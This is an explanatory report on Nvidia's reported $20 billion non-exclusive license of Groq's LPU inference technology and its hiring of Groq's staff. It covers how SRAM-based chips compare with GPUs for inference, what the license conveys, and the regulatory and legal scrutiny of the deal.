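# Nvidia's $20 billion licensing agreement with Groq and the end of OpenAI's talks with Groq

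## Background: the companies and the market for running AI models

On December 24, 2025, Groq, a Californian startup that designs chips for running artificial intelligence models quickly, announced that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, had licensed Groq's technology. The license is non-exclusive, so Groq may keep using the technology and license it to others. Groq's founder Jonathan Ross, its president Sunny Madra and other employees were to join Nvidia, while Groq would continue as an independent company under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards. The announcement gave no price, but press reports put it at $20 billion, which would make this Nvidia's largest deal. The previous record, according to Outlook Business' *What Nvidia-Groq $20Bn Deal Means*, was the $7 billion purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, in 2019.

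Nearly six weeks after the deal, Reuters' *OpenAI is unsatisfied with some Nvidia chips and looking for alternatives* (2026) reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had been negotiating with Groq for computing power. One unnamed source told the news agency that Nvidia's deal had ended those talks. Nvidia got Groq's technology, and many of the people who understood it, without buying the company. Two US senators and two former Groq engineers who held its stock have since argued that the deal was effectively a takeover.

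### Training, inference and memory

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of weights: billions of numbers that determine what text the model produces from a given input. Training is the long and expensive computation that sets those numbers. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers, and it happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question or has a model generate code. Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman (2025) pointed out in *Nvidia’s Groq bet* that a trained model is a sunk cost until inference turns it into a service that earns revenue.

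Models read and produce text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. In the stage of inference called decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the steps have to run in order.

Latency is how long one user waits, and throughput is how much a machine serves in total, usually measured in tokens per second across all its users. Improving one often worsens the other. Suppose one machine serves 100 people at once at 20 tokens per second each, while a second machine at the same price serves ten people at 100 tokens per second each. The first machine has twice the throughput (2,000 tokens per second against 1,000), so each token costs its owner half as much. But a 500-token answer takes 25 seconds on the first machine and five on the second. Someone reading the answer in a chat window as it appears may hardly care, but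 a program that needs twenty such answers in a row before it can report back will take more than eight minutes on the first machine and less than two on the second.

Most of this work runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), which chipmakers first built to draw images for video games. GPUs suit AI because they can do many simple calculations at once. Those in AI data centers keep a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor. HBM holds a lot of data but is slower to read than SRAM, the memory on the processor chip itself. SRAM takes up room on the chip and is expensive per byte, so one chip can hold only a little of it. A chip doing inference spends relatively more of its time fetching data than calculating, according to Reuters, so chips that rely on SRAM can answer faster.

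By late 2025 inference was a large business, and the industry expected it to grow. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a podcast that it already accounted for more than 40% of AI-related revenue. He also predicted that it would grow a billionfold, a figure best read as promotion. That November he told stock analysts that inference was "really, really hard". Goldman attributed the difficulty to the need to serve millions of people at once with guaranteed low latency while keeping costs down, and to AI agents, which add to the load by working through tasks in many steps.

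### Nvidia, OpenAI and Cerebras in late 2025

Nvidia had roughly 90% of the market for high-end data center GPUs, according to a letter that US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) sent to Huang three months after the deal. Demand so exceeded supply that buyers had to wait. In October 2025 Nvidia's market value reached $5 trillion, a record for any company. Its cash and short-term investments had grown from $13.3 billion in early 2023 to $60.6 billion, according to Outlook Business.

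Nvidia kept its customers partly through its CUDA software platform. Developers use CUDA to write programs for Nvidia's chips, and those programs are difficult to move to another maker's hardware. Warren and Blumenthal counted this among the company's anticompetitive practices. They also quoted Huang's 2024 remark about the cost of owning and running Nvidia's hardware: "even when the competitor's chips are free, it's not cheap enough."

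The 90% figure covers only GPUs, so it overstates how secure Nvidia's position in inference was. The senators described inference as the more competitive market and cited a forecast that it would make up over half of all AI workloads by 2030. AMD sold rival GPUs. Google had its own chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Reuters reported that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude relied more heavily on TPUs than OpenAI's products did. Several startups were designing chips only for inference.

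OpenAI bought computing power on a very large scale, and a company spokesperson told Reuters that Nvidia powered "the vast majority" of its inference fleet. In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest as much as $100 billion in OpenAI, which would give Nvidia a stake and OpenAI cash to buy advanced chips. People expected the deal to close within weeks, but the companies were still negotiating at the start of February 2026. Meanwhile, OpenAI had signed agreements with AMD and others for GPUs that compete with Nvidia's, and during 2025 it had begun looking at startups whose chips carry large amounts of SRAM.

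Groq and Cerebras were two of those startups. Chipmakers normally cut a round wafer of silicon into many chips, but Cerebras makes the wafer into one chip the size of a dinner plate, so that a very large model can run on a single piece of silicon. *After Nvidia's Groq deal, meet the other AI chip startups* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Cerebras had filed to go public by the time of the deal, after an earlier delay. Andrew Feldman, its chief executive, responded to the deal on X. He wrote that the belief that Nvidia's GPUs were all anyone needed for AI had been a moat for Nvidia, and that the moat was now gone. Feldman had an interest in saying so, as the head of a rival about to go public, but Nvidia's decision to pay $20 billion for another kind of chip gives his claim some support.

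The rest of the field was smaller. D-Matrix, which Microsoft backs, raised $275 million in late 2025 at a valuation of $2 billion. Intel had reportedly signed a preliminary agreement to buy SambaNova. Fractile, a newer British company, was also working on AI chips. Matt Murphy, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, told Goldman that there were not more such companies because many venture investors gave up on the sector 10 or 15 years ago. He said they were put off by the large amount of capital chips need, the years a product takes to reach the market and the difficulty of predicting the outcome.

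### Groq before the deal

Groq is unrelated to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, though Ross once sent Musk a sarcastic cease-and-desist letter over the similar names. Ross started working on chips at Google, where he helped invent the TPU, according to Goldman (2024), in *Nvidia challenger Groq just raised $640 million for its AI chips*. Electronic Design's *AI Chip Startup Led by Ex-Google Engineer Raises $300 Million* (2021) credits him more specifically with co-founding the project that produced the TPU. He left to start Groq in 2016. Groq's chip, which it calls an LPU (language processing unit), is only for inference and keeps a model's weights in SRAM.

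Groq was a small company for years. In April 2021 it raised $300 million in its third major funding round, led by the investment firms Tiger Global Management and D1 Capital. According to Groq (2021), this brought its total funding to $367 million. It had 122 employees at the end of 2020 and planned to have about 250 by the end of 2021. In August 2024 it had 200.

A demonstration changed Groq's fortunes. The company had struggled to show potential users what its chips could do, so in February 2024 it put its own chatbot on its website, running openly available models such as Meta's Llama. A developer then posted a short video of a model from the French company Mistral producing answers of hundreds of words in less than a second on Groq's hardware. The video spread widely. Ross told Goldman that it was "100% a game changer", and within six months 300,000 developers were using GroqCloud, which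 lets customers run models on LPUs in Groq's own data centers. In August 2024 the company raised $640 million at a valuation of $2.8 billion, in a round led by the asset manager BlackRock.

Very few of those developers paid. Ross said at the time that Groq had opened paid access to "little over 30 customers" because it lacked the capacity to serve more. In September 2025, Groq (2025) reported more than two million developers, but that figure shows how many people had access to the service and gives little indication of how much they spent on it.

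The September 2025 release announced another $750 million at a valuation of $6.9 billion, including the new money. Disruptive, a Dallas investment firm that has put nearly $350 million into Groq in total, led the round, and BlackRock, Samsung and Cisco took part. Çıtak (2025), in *AI chip startup Groq raises $750 million at a $6.9 billion valuation*, cites an estimate from the data company PitchBook that Groq has raised more than $3 billion in total. The rounds above and the money raised before 2021 total only about $1.76 billion, so PitchBook may have counted other kinds of financing.

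People familiar with the discussions told Reuters that, before Nvidia's license, investors had shown interest in funding Groq at a valuation of roughly $14 billion. A round at that price would have about doubled Groq's valuation again, but the last round known to have closed before the deal valued the company at $6.9 billion.

Groq sold access to its technology over the internet through GroqCloud, and customers could also have clusters of LPUs installed on their own premises. It offered open models, which anyone can run, from Meta, Google and OpenAI. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, lists Bell Canada among the telecommunications companies that bought Groq's systems and data center services. Saudi Arabia made the largest commitment, in a collaboration worth $1.5 billion. On December 18, 2025, six days before the Nvidia announcement, Groq announced a partnership with the US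 Department of Energy.

Around the time of the Saudi agreement, Groq forecast more than $2 billion in revenue for 2025, but it later cut that to just over $500 million, according to Techzine's *Groq aims to raise $600 million in new investment round*. The Information, which broke the news, noted that the cut came soon after Groq had shared the higher projections with investors. A Groq spokesperson said the company had moved some of the revenue to 2026 because it could not get enough data center capacity, which matches what Ross had said about capacity a year earlier. A lack of data center space is a less serious problem for a chip company than a lack of buyers. But the explanation is Groq's own, and the forecast does not show how much of the missing revenue would have come from customers who were ready to buy.

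Groq's lower revenue target for the year was still in place when Nvidia made its deal. Investors had valued Groq in September at about 14 times that target. The $20 billion reported in December was 40 times the target and nearly three times the September valuation.

### Timeline

- December 24, 2025: Groq announces the non-exclusive license to Nvidia and the departure of Ross, Madra and other staff to Nvidia.
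- February 2, 2026: Reuters reports, on the word of one source, that the deal shut down OpenAI's talks with Groq.
- March 19, 2026: Senators Warren and Blumenthal write to Huang to ask for the terms of the deal and whether Nvidia chose its structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny.
- August 2026: Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, a rack of inference chips based on the licensed technology, is in full production.
- September 9, 2026: The New York Times reports that the US Justice Department is investigating the deal, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026).
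- October 2, 2026: Two former Groq engineers who held its stock sue Groq's directors and a former officer in the Delaware Court of Chancery, according to Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'* and, for the date, Kwon (2026), in *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전*.

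## Why chips with memory on board answer faster

To produce a token for one user, a chip multiplies the model's weights by numbers that stand for the text so far, and each weight first has to travel from memory to the multiplying circuits. The chip uses it once and has to fetch it again for the next token. It also reads the KV cache, where the model keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it need not compute them again. What limits decode is therefore memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can read per second, according to *TileLens* (2026). For a single user, this sets a minimum time per token:

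time per token ≥ bytes read per token ÷ memory bandwidth

A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so a GPU has to read 70 gigabytes per token if the model has 70 billion weights of one byte each. A recent GPU such as Nvidia's B200 reads its HBM at about 8 terabytes per second. Each token therefore takes at least 8.75 milliseconds, and one user gets at most about 114 tokens per second. Faster arithmetic would hardly help. In the simulations in *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025), a higher clock speed did little for decode once memory had become the limit, while more bandwidth raised the maximum performance, with diminishing returns.

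Real GPUs come fairly close to this limit. In December 2024, Nvidia measured 51 tokens per second when it ran Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model of this size, for one user on its H200 GPU at one byte per weight. The H200 reads its memory at 4.8 terabytes per second, which allows at most 69 tokens per second.

Many newer models are mixture-of-experts models, which, unlike dense models, use only some of their weights for each token. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion weights but uses about 17 billion per token. This reduces the bytes a chip must read per token, but all 400 billion weights still have to be stored, which is a major constraint when the memory is SRAM.

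### How the LPU works

Groq's engineers described their design in two papers at ISCA, a leading conference on computer architecture. In the first, *Think Fast* (Abts, Ross and colleagues, 2020), they called the chip a tensor streaming processor and tested it on image recognition. It classified 20,400 images per second, taking them one at a time, which they said was four times the rate of other modern GPUs and accelerators. So Groq was designing for speed on single requests well before chatbots created a large market for it.

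Most processors use SRAM as a cache, which holds copies of recently used data, and fetch anything missing from slower memory outside the chip. The LPU keeps the weights themselves in SRAM and has neither a cache nor external memory. Its SRAM lies in 88 strips, next to strips of circuits that multiply, add or rearrange numbers. Data flows across the chip past these strips, and each circuit works on it as it goes by, as on an assembly line. One circuit can pass its result to the next without writing it back to memory.

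The LPU's compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip, schedules every operation in advance. It sets the clock cycle in which each of the chip's 144 instruction queues will issue each instruction, and it tracks where every piece of data will be at that moment. A GPU leaves many of these decisions, such as which of two circuits may use a connection first, to hardware that makes them while the program runs. The LPU omits that hardware, so its instruction control takes up less than 3% of the chip's area.

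It also makes the timing predictable, because the compiler can calculate exactly how many cycles a program will take. Caches make a processor faster on average, but they don't limit how long the worst case can take. This is a bigger problem when hundreds of chips must wait for each other's results than on a single chip, since one late chip delays all the others.

The second paper, *A Software-defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-scale Machine Learning* (Abts, Kimmell and colleagues, 2022), extended the fixed schedule from one chip to thousands. Each LPU has its own clock, and the clocks drift apart. Linked chips therefore exchange counter values every 256 cycles, and the compiler inserts short pauses to bring them back into step. The compiler also schedules the traffic between chips. In an ordinary network, a processor requests data from another and waits for the reply. An LPU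 sends the data without a request because the compiler has already calculated when the other chip will need it.

Eight chips form a node, and nine nodes fill a rack of 72. One node per rack is a spare. The largest system in the paper has 145 racks with 10,440 chips and more than two terabytes of SRAM. Any chip can reach any part of that memory in under three microseconds. Resending data after a cable error would upset the schedule, so each link carries extra bits that let the receiver repair simple errors. After a serious error, the system runs the whole computation again.

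The fixed schedule makes the LPU rigid. The chip has no branch instructions, which programs ordinarily use to choose between two paths as they run. Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel (2026) pointed out in *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* that a program compiled for a certain number of simultaneous requests must always run with exactly that number.

### The 70-billion-weight model on LPUs

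Each first-generation chip has 230 megabytes of SRAM and a memory bandwidth of up to 80 terabytes per second, according to the product brief from Groq (2024). The 2020 paper gives a matching capacity of 220 mebibytes but a lower bandwidth, even at a clock speed slightly above the product's. Its figures are about 55 terabytes per second for the SRAM and 20 for the streams that carry data to and from the circuits. The brief's figure may measure something else. Even at 55 terabytes per second, one LPU reads its memory almost seven times as fast as a B200.

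The drawback of on-chip SRAM is its small capacity. At 230 megabytes per chip, 70 gigabytes of weights fill 305 chips, whereas a single B200 can hold them all. In practice the number is higher, because the SRAM must also hold instructions and KV caches. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a figure of about 576 LPUs in nine racks. This matches Groq's design, in which each rack has 72 chips, including a spare node of eight, which leaves 576 in use across the nine racks.

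A model's layers run in order, so the chips holding a later layer cannot start until the earlier ones have finished. If all 305 chips could read their weights at the same moment, the formula would allow more than 300,000 tokens per second. If only one chip reads at a time, the limit is set by that chip's bandwidth. At 80 terabytes per second, the model produces at most about 1,140 tokens per second. At 20 terabytes per second, the 2020 paper's figure for the streams, the maximum is 286 tokens per second.

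Groq's measured speed on models of this size is about 300 tokens per second. It may be partly luck that the calculated figure of 286 is so close, because Groq can also split a layer over several chips, which then read in parallel but lose time exchanging results. The calculation still shows why hundreds of chips give one user several times the speed of a GPU rather than hundreds of times.

Larger models need still more chips. In 2025 Groq offered Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Ling cited it in *Inside the LPU* as proof of the design's speed. At one byte each, Kimi K2's weights would fill more than 4,300 LPUs. Cerebras also needs multiple chips for large models, but fewer. Its current wafer-sized chip has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, according to heise online's *Tension between Nvidia and OpenAI*, so two could hold the 70-billion-weight model.

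### Three ways in which GPUs catch up

The formula assumes one user, one GPU and one token generated each time the weights are read. Companies that run models on GPUs can change all three.

Batching means serving many users at once. At each step, the GPU reads the weights once and uses them to produce a token for every user in the batch, so each additional user adds only a KV cache to the bytes it must read. For Llama 3.3 70B, a cache covering 10,000 tokens takes up about 1.6 gigabytes at one byte per value. With one user, a B200 must read just under 72 gigabytes per step, which allows 112 tokens per second. With 32 users, it must read about 122 gigabytes, and each user can get up to 65 tokens per second. Speed per user falls by about 40%, but total output rises almost nineteenfold, to about 2,100 tokens per second.

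An LPU system gains less from this because its caches also need SRAM. Each of those 32 users would take up another seven chips. Groq instead gets much of its throughput by working on several users' tokens at the same time, each in a group of chips that holds different layers. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that chips of the LPU type still have to trade throughput against latency.

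Usami and colleagues measured the effect of batching. They ran Llama 2 7B, a small model, on a rack of 72 LPUs and on a single Nvidia A100, a GPU from 2020, with inputs and outputs of 100 to 1,600 tokens. The rack took about 3 milliseconds per token, and the A100 took 12 to 14 when it served one request. The rack could serve only one request at a time because the model and one full-length cache filled nearly all its SRAM. With more than four requests at once, the A100 produced more tokens per second in total than the rack. It produced 2,144 tokens per second with 32 short requests, against about 330 for the rack. With 32 long requests it produced only 553, because the caches no longer fitted into its memory and some requests had to queue.

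In speculative decoding, a small "draft" model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Each correct guess saves a reading of the large model's weights. In Nvidia's December 2024 test, a draft model with one billion weights raised the H200's speed from 51 tokens per second to 182. The technique also works on LPUs. That same month, Groq introduced a faster version of Llama 3.3 70B. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and the companies hosting them, measured it at 1,665 tokens per second. Groq's ordinary version had reached 276. The faster version cost 25% more per output token and at first accepted only 8,000 tokens of context. Speculative decoding helps most when a machine has few users, because checking the guesses uses computing capacity that a large batch would otherwise need.

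The third method is to split the model across GPUs. If eight B200s each hold an eighth of every layer, they can read their shares at the same time, with a combined bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second. The limit for the 70-billion-weight model then rises from 114 tokens per second to 914. But the GPUs have to combine their results at every layer, and this exchange takes up a larger share of the total time as reading gets faster. Groq's scheduled network addresses this delay, so Groq had more than SRAM to offer a GPU maker.

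### Measured speeds

The table gives output speeds in tokens per second for one user. Artificial Analysis measured all of them except the H200's, which is Nvidia's own figure. The May 2025 speeds come from Tom's Hardware's *DGX B200 Blackwell node sets world record, breaking over 1,000 TPS/user*, except the speed of Cerebras's chip, which comes from Cerebras. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open mixture-of-experts model, in August 2025.

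| Model and date | Groq | Cerebras | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, December 2024 | 276 | – | 51 (one H200) |
| Llama 4 Maverick, May 2025 | just under 300 | 2,522 | 1,038 (eight B200s) |
| gpt-oss-120b, April 2026 | 473 | 1,652 | 615 (Fireworks) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, August 2026 | 320 | – | 129 (Microsoft Azure) |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2026 | 478 | 1,851 | 328 (Databricks) |

Groq (2024) reports that in its first public test, in January 2024, it ran Llama 2 70B at 241 tokens per second, more than double the speed of any other host. Groq was still the fastest host of Llama 3.3 70B in August 2026, slightly ahead of SambaNova, and Artificial Analysis found it about two and a half times as fast as Azure, which came third.

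Groq had fallen behind on newer models. Eight Nvidia B200s ran Llama 4 Maverick more than three times as fast as Groq, though in a demonstration with heavily tuned software. Nvidia acknowledged that speculative decoding and other optimizations had made the system four times as fast as Nvidia's earlier best. Most commercial hosts ran the same model at less than 200 tokens per second. By April 2026, however, a customer could buy GPU service that was faster than Groq's. Fireworks, which hosts models on GPUs, ran gpt-oss-120b at 615 tokens per second, against 473 for Groq, according to Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120B (low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*.

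Cerebras beat both by a wide margin every time. Its chips use SRAM, as Groq's do, so the kind of memory cannot explain the difference. Cerebras is probably faster partly because it keeps far more of a model on each piece of silicon, so data has fewer connections to cross. Groq was also still selling a chip it had described in 2020, made with a 14-nanometer process that was old by then. These speeds are therefore weak evidence of what the same design could do on newer silicon.

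Groq has also maintained that its speed does not reduce the quality of answers. Ling wrote that other hardware stores weights with fewer digits to save time, which forces a choice between fast answers and accurate ones, and that the LPU avoids this. Artificial Analysis now checks how much of a model's accuracy each host preserves. In August 2026 Groq's version of gpt-oss-120b scored 86% of the reference, Cerebras's 87% and SambaNova's 98%, according to Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*. These results do not support Ling's claim, though number formats are only one possible cause of the differences, since a host's other settings also affect the score.

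### Energy and cost per token

Groq advertised its LPUs as up to ten times as fast and up to ten times as energy-efficient as GPUs. The speed claim holds against one older GPU. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that Groq ran a 70-billion-weight model at 300 tokens per second, roughly ten times the speed of an H100, the H200's predecessor. But Groq used 576 chips in that comparison with a single H100, and it was slower than eight B200s.

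The same survey gives the LPU's energy use as about 1 to 3 joules per token. Whether that is realistic depends on how many users the system serves at once. An LPU draws 185 watts on average, according to Groq's product brief, so 576 of them draw about 107 kilowatts. If they served a single user at 300 tokens per second, each token would take more than 350 joules. The system would have to serve about 120 users at that speed to use 3 joules per token, and about 355 users to use 1 joule.

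A GPU's energy per token varies just as widely. The H200 that produced 51 tokens per second for one user is rated at 700 watts, or about 14 joules per token. A fully loaded LPU system is indeed five to fourteen times as efficient as that. Batching removes the advantage. A B200 running Llama 3.3 70B processes 6,127 tokens per second when each user gets 50, according to SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Llama 3.3 70B*. At a rated power of about 1,000 watts, that is 0.16 joules per token. The requests in this test had eight input tokens for every output token, and input tokens take less work. If the 6,127 includes input tokens, the energy per output token could be as high as 1.5 joules, about the same as the LPU's.

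These estimates use the chips' power ratings and leave out servers and cooling. They also compare a 14-nanometer LPU with a much newer GPU. But they suggest that the tenfold efficiency gain exists only when the LPUs are fully used and the GPU is barely used, which is not how a company with many customers runs its GPUs.

Prices support the same conclusion. In August 2026 Groq charged $0.61 per million tokens for Llama 3.3 70B, weighted for a typical mix of input and output, while the cheapest host, DeepInfra, charged $0.12. Artificial Analysis measured DeepInfra at only 17 tokens per second, so Groq was almost twenty times as fast at five times the price. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of running the model on B200s at $0.078 per million tokens, again at 50 tokens per second for each user. Groq was selling speed at a premium, but its price does not reveal its costs, because a young company may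 sell at a loss to win customers. On gpt-oss-120b, Cerebras charged the most of the 18 hosts that Artificial Analysis compared in April, at 4.5 times the lowest price.

### Using both kinds of chip together

The Llama 2 7B test exposed another weakness of Groq's rack, its slow prefill. Prefill is the stage before decode, in which the model processes the user's input. All the input tokens are known at the start, so a GPU can work on them in parallel and read the weights only a few times. With an input of 1,600 tokens, the A100 produced its first output token after about a tenth of a second, while the LPU rack took more than four seconds. Much of that gap comes from the program Groq supplied, which handled input tokens one by one, and GroqCloud responds far sooner. Even so, prefill depends on computing power, which GPUs have plenty of.

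Usami and colleagues then calculated how long requests would take if the A100 did the prefill and the LPUs did the decode. The GPU would have to send the KV cache across a network, which takes about 0.2 milliseconds per input token on an ordinary 25-gigabit connection. But each output token would arrive roughly 10 milliseconds sooner than from the GPU. The combination is faster than the A100 alone unless the input is about 42 to 52 times as long as the output. With 5,000 tokens of input, for example, it is faster once the answer is longer than about 120 tokens.

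They did not build such a system or consider its cost, and they noted that no standard method existed for moving a KV cache between a GPU and another kind of chip. Nvidia was better placed than anyone to develop one because it already made the GPUs. It has since designed its Groq 3 LPX to work alongside them.

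## What Nvidia licensed and whom it hired

To build its own LPUs, Nvidia needed a license to Groq's patents and, in practice, access to Groq's trade secrets. A US patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, and a patent license is essentially a promise not to use that right against the license holder. Groq's patents and papers explain how an LPU works, but a chip company normally keeps its detailed circuit layouts and its compiler's source code secret. A technology license often requires the owner to share such material.

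Because the license is non-exclusive, Groq keeps all its other rights, and Nvidia can't stop it from licensing the technology to others unless the contract allows that. If a company copied the LPU without permission, Groq could sue for patent infringement, but Nvidia could not. If Groq sold the patents, the buyer would have to honor Nvidia's license.

Under an exclusive license, Groq would have promised to license nobody else and, as the term is usually understood, to stop using the technology itself. Nvidia could then have sued infringers, normally with Groq as co-plaintiff. An assignment makes the buyer the owner of the patents, so the seller needs permission to keep using its own inventions. In an asset purchase, the buyer acquires selected property, such as patents, machines and customer contracts, and the seller remains a company with whatever is left. A buyer of all the shares gets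 the company itself. The company still owns its patents, but the new owner appoints the directors and so decides who gets a license and whom to sue.

| Form of deal | Who may use the LPU technology afterwards | Who may stop others from using it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-exclusive license | Groq, Nvidia and anyone else Groq licenses | Groq |
| Exclusive license | Nvidia (and Groq, if the contract reserves that right) | Nvidia, usually together with Groq |
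| Assignment of patents | Nvidia and anyone it licenses | Nvidia, even against Groq |
| Purchase of assets | Nvidia, for whatever patents and designs it bought | Nvidia, for the same items |
| Purchase of all shares | Groq, under Nvidia's control, and anyone Groq licenses | Groq, on Nvidia's instructions |

Of the five forms, Nvidia chose the one that conveys the weakest legal rights. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (2026) pointed out that a non-exclusive license does not transfer control. But none of the five forms transfers people. Even the buyer of a whole company has to persuade its engineers to stay, and Nvidia could make job offers to Groq's engineers without owning anything of Groq's.

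### What the two companies have stated

Groq announced the deal in five sentences totaling about 90 words. In *Nvidia pays Groq $20B without technically acquiring it*, Techzine called this possibly the most concise press release it had ever seen for a deal of that size. Groq wrote that the license covers its "inference technology" but did not define the term. Edwards, the new chief executive, had been Groq's finance chief. GroqCloud was to continue without interruption.

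Groq said that as "part of this agreement", Ross, Madra and others would join Nvidia to "advance and scale the licensed technology". The people who had developed the LPU at Groq would continue that work at Nvidia. The Next Web wrote that a license followed by a round of hiring looks, on paper, like two normal business decisions, but Groq's wording makes the hiring part of the same deal as the license.

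Nvidia gave more detail in its report to shareholders early in 2026, which is better evidence than a press release because auditors check it. Nvidia said it had obtained a non-exclusive license for language processing unit technology and hired some of Groq's employees, but had bought no customer contracts, existing products or equity interests. Groq therefore kept its customers, its obligations to them, and the chips and racks it was already selling. Constellation Research compared the deal with Meta's hiring of Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data-labeling company Scale AI, though Meta, unlike Nvidia, also invested in the company.

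Nvidia's list of things it did not buy does not include patents. In a March letter, Senators Warren and Blumenthal asked Huang who would own the LPU's intellectual property (Senator Warren's office, 2026). Groq presumably still owns the patents, since Nvidia would not need to license them if it owned them.

### The first reports of a purchase

On December 24, CNBC's *Nvidia buying AI chip startup Groq for about $20 billion* broke the news of the deal, reporting that Nvidia had agreed to buy Groq for cash. It cited Alex Davis, chief executive of Groq's investor Disruptive. Groq published its announcement after that report, according to Constellation Research. By 5:28 p.m. that day in New York, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025) described the deal as a license, under which Nvidia had paid for the right to use Groq's technology and would build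 Groq's chip design into future products.

Nellis (2025) reported in *Nvidia to license Groq technology, hire executives* that neither company commented on CNBC's report, though a person close to Nvidia confirmed the license. Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal looks a lot like an acquisition* that Nvidia corrected the first headlines within hours. According to ARY News' *Nvidia signs licensing deal with AI rival Groq, hires founder Jonathan Ross* (2025), Nvidia told the news site TechCrunch that it was not acquiring Groq but declined to describe the full scope of the deal.

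CNBC then revised its story to say that Nvidia was buying Groq's assets rather than Groq itself. The revised version appeared as MSNBC's *Nvidia buying AI chip startup Groq's assets for about $20 billion*. Davis told CNBC that Nvidia was getting all the assets except the young cloud business.

Davis was in a good position to know about the deal, because Disruptive had invested more than half a billion dollars in Groq, according to CNBC. But investors care mainly about the payout, which here resembled the proceeds of a sale, so Davis may have described the deal as it looked to a shareholder. Axios' *Scoop* (2025), citing sources close to the deal, reported that most shareholders would receive a payment per share based on the $20 billion valuation, even though no equity was changing hands. Taken literally, Davis's version conflicts with Nvidia's later report to its own shareholders, because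 Groq's assets included its existing products, which Nvidia did not buy. The letter from Senator Warren's office nevertheless repeats CNBC's phrase "all of Groq's assets" to describe what Nvidia would get.

Huang wrote in an email to Nvidia's staff that the company planned to integrate Groq's low-latency processors into its "AI factory architecture", Nvidia's term for its design of AI data centers, to serve more kinds of inference and real-time work. He said Nvidia was hiring talented people and licensing Groq's intellectual property, but "we are not acquiring Groq as a company", according to Wccftech's *No, NVIDIA Isn’t Acquiring Groq, But Jensen Just Executed a ‘Surgical’ Masterclass*.

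Because of its last three words, Huang's sentence rules out only a purchase of the company's shares. He could have written it even if Nvidia had bought every patent, chip and machine Groq had. Nvidia's statement to TechCrunch was just as narrow. Only the report to shareholders also ruled out a purchase of products and customer contracts.

### How many people moved

Groq named only Ross and Madra in its announcement. Four days after the deal, Axios reported that around 90% of Groq's employees were said to be joining Nvidia. In October 2026, Kwon put the number hired at about 150 to 200 engineers, drawing on CNBC and the Financial Times.

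Kwon's figure of 150 to 200 people matches Axios's 90% only if Groq had between 167 and 222 employees. That is possible, since Groq had 200 in August 2024, but it had since raised another $750 million and may well have grown. Kwon's count of engineers leaves out salespeople and other staff, which could explain part of any difference. The Axios figure was also an expectation, and some of those people may have turned Nvidia down. The senators asked Huang what percentage of Groq's workforce Nvidia had hired or would hire.

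Which people left matters more for the future of the LPU. Nellis reported that members of the engineering team would go with Ross and Madra, and The Next Web wrote that Groq had lost its senior engineers. The two former Groq engineers who are suing its directors say the deal gave Nvidia the LPU and the team that built it, according to Downing (2026), in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*. They probably know who built what, but they are also seeking money based on that claim. Even so, losing 150 engineers would severely hurt a company of Groq's size.

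The terms for employees gave many of them a reason to stay at Nvidia. Startup employees usually receive part of their pay in shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years. According to Axios, employees who moved to Nvidia would get cash for their vested Groq shares and Nvidia stock that vests on a schedule for their unvested ones. Someone who leaves early would normally lose any unvested stock. About 50 people would instead receive their entire stock packages in cash. Employees who stayed at Groq would get cash for their vested shares and a financial interest in the continuing company.

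### Terms that remain private

The contract itself is not public, and several of its terms would change what the license is worth to each side:

- How long the license lasts. Nvidia is writing off the value of the technology over five years, but that is an estimate of how long it will be useful, and the license could run for longer or shorter. US patents generally last 20 years from filing. Groq started in 2016, so patents on its own inventions could last until at least 2036.
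- What Nvidia may use the technology for. The parties to a license can restrict it to certain products or markets. Nvidia's plans show that it may build inference chips for data centers. Whether it could also put the design into a car or a laptop is unknown.
- Who gets later improvements. Engineers normally sign over their inventions to their employer, so what the former Groq team invents at Nvidia will most likely belong to Nvidia. Groq may have negotiated a right to use those inventions. If it did not, its technology and Nvidia's version of it will grow apart. Nor is it known whether Nvidia has a right to anything that Groq's remaining engineers invent.
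- Whether Nvidia may sublicense. The holder of a non-exclusive patent license ordinarily cannot pass it on without the owner's consent. Customers who buy Nvidia's chips need no license of their own, but another chipmaker that wanted to build LPUs under Nvidia's license would need Groq's agreement or a clause that allows it.
- What Groq has promised not to do. It may have agreed not to license certain competitors, not to design certain chips or not to hire its engineers back. A ban on licensing AMD and Google, for example, would still leave the license non-exclusive in the strict sense, since Groq could license others, but it would shut out two of the companies most likely to want one.

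Some of this may still become public. The US Justice Department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to The Next Web, and the lawsuit in Delaware could bring parts of the contract into court.

### What a rival would get from the same license

Suppose Groq is free to grant AMD the same license Nvidia has and does so, and that the license includes the circuit layouts and the compiler's source code. AMD could then build LPUs without Groq suing it over patents. It would start from Groq's old 14-nanometer design and any newer ones Groq had finished before the team left.

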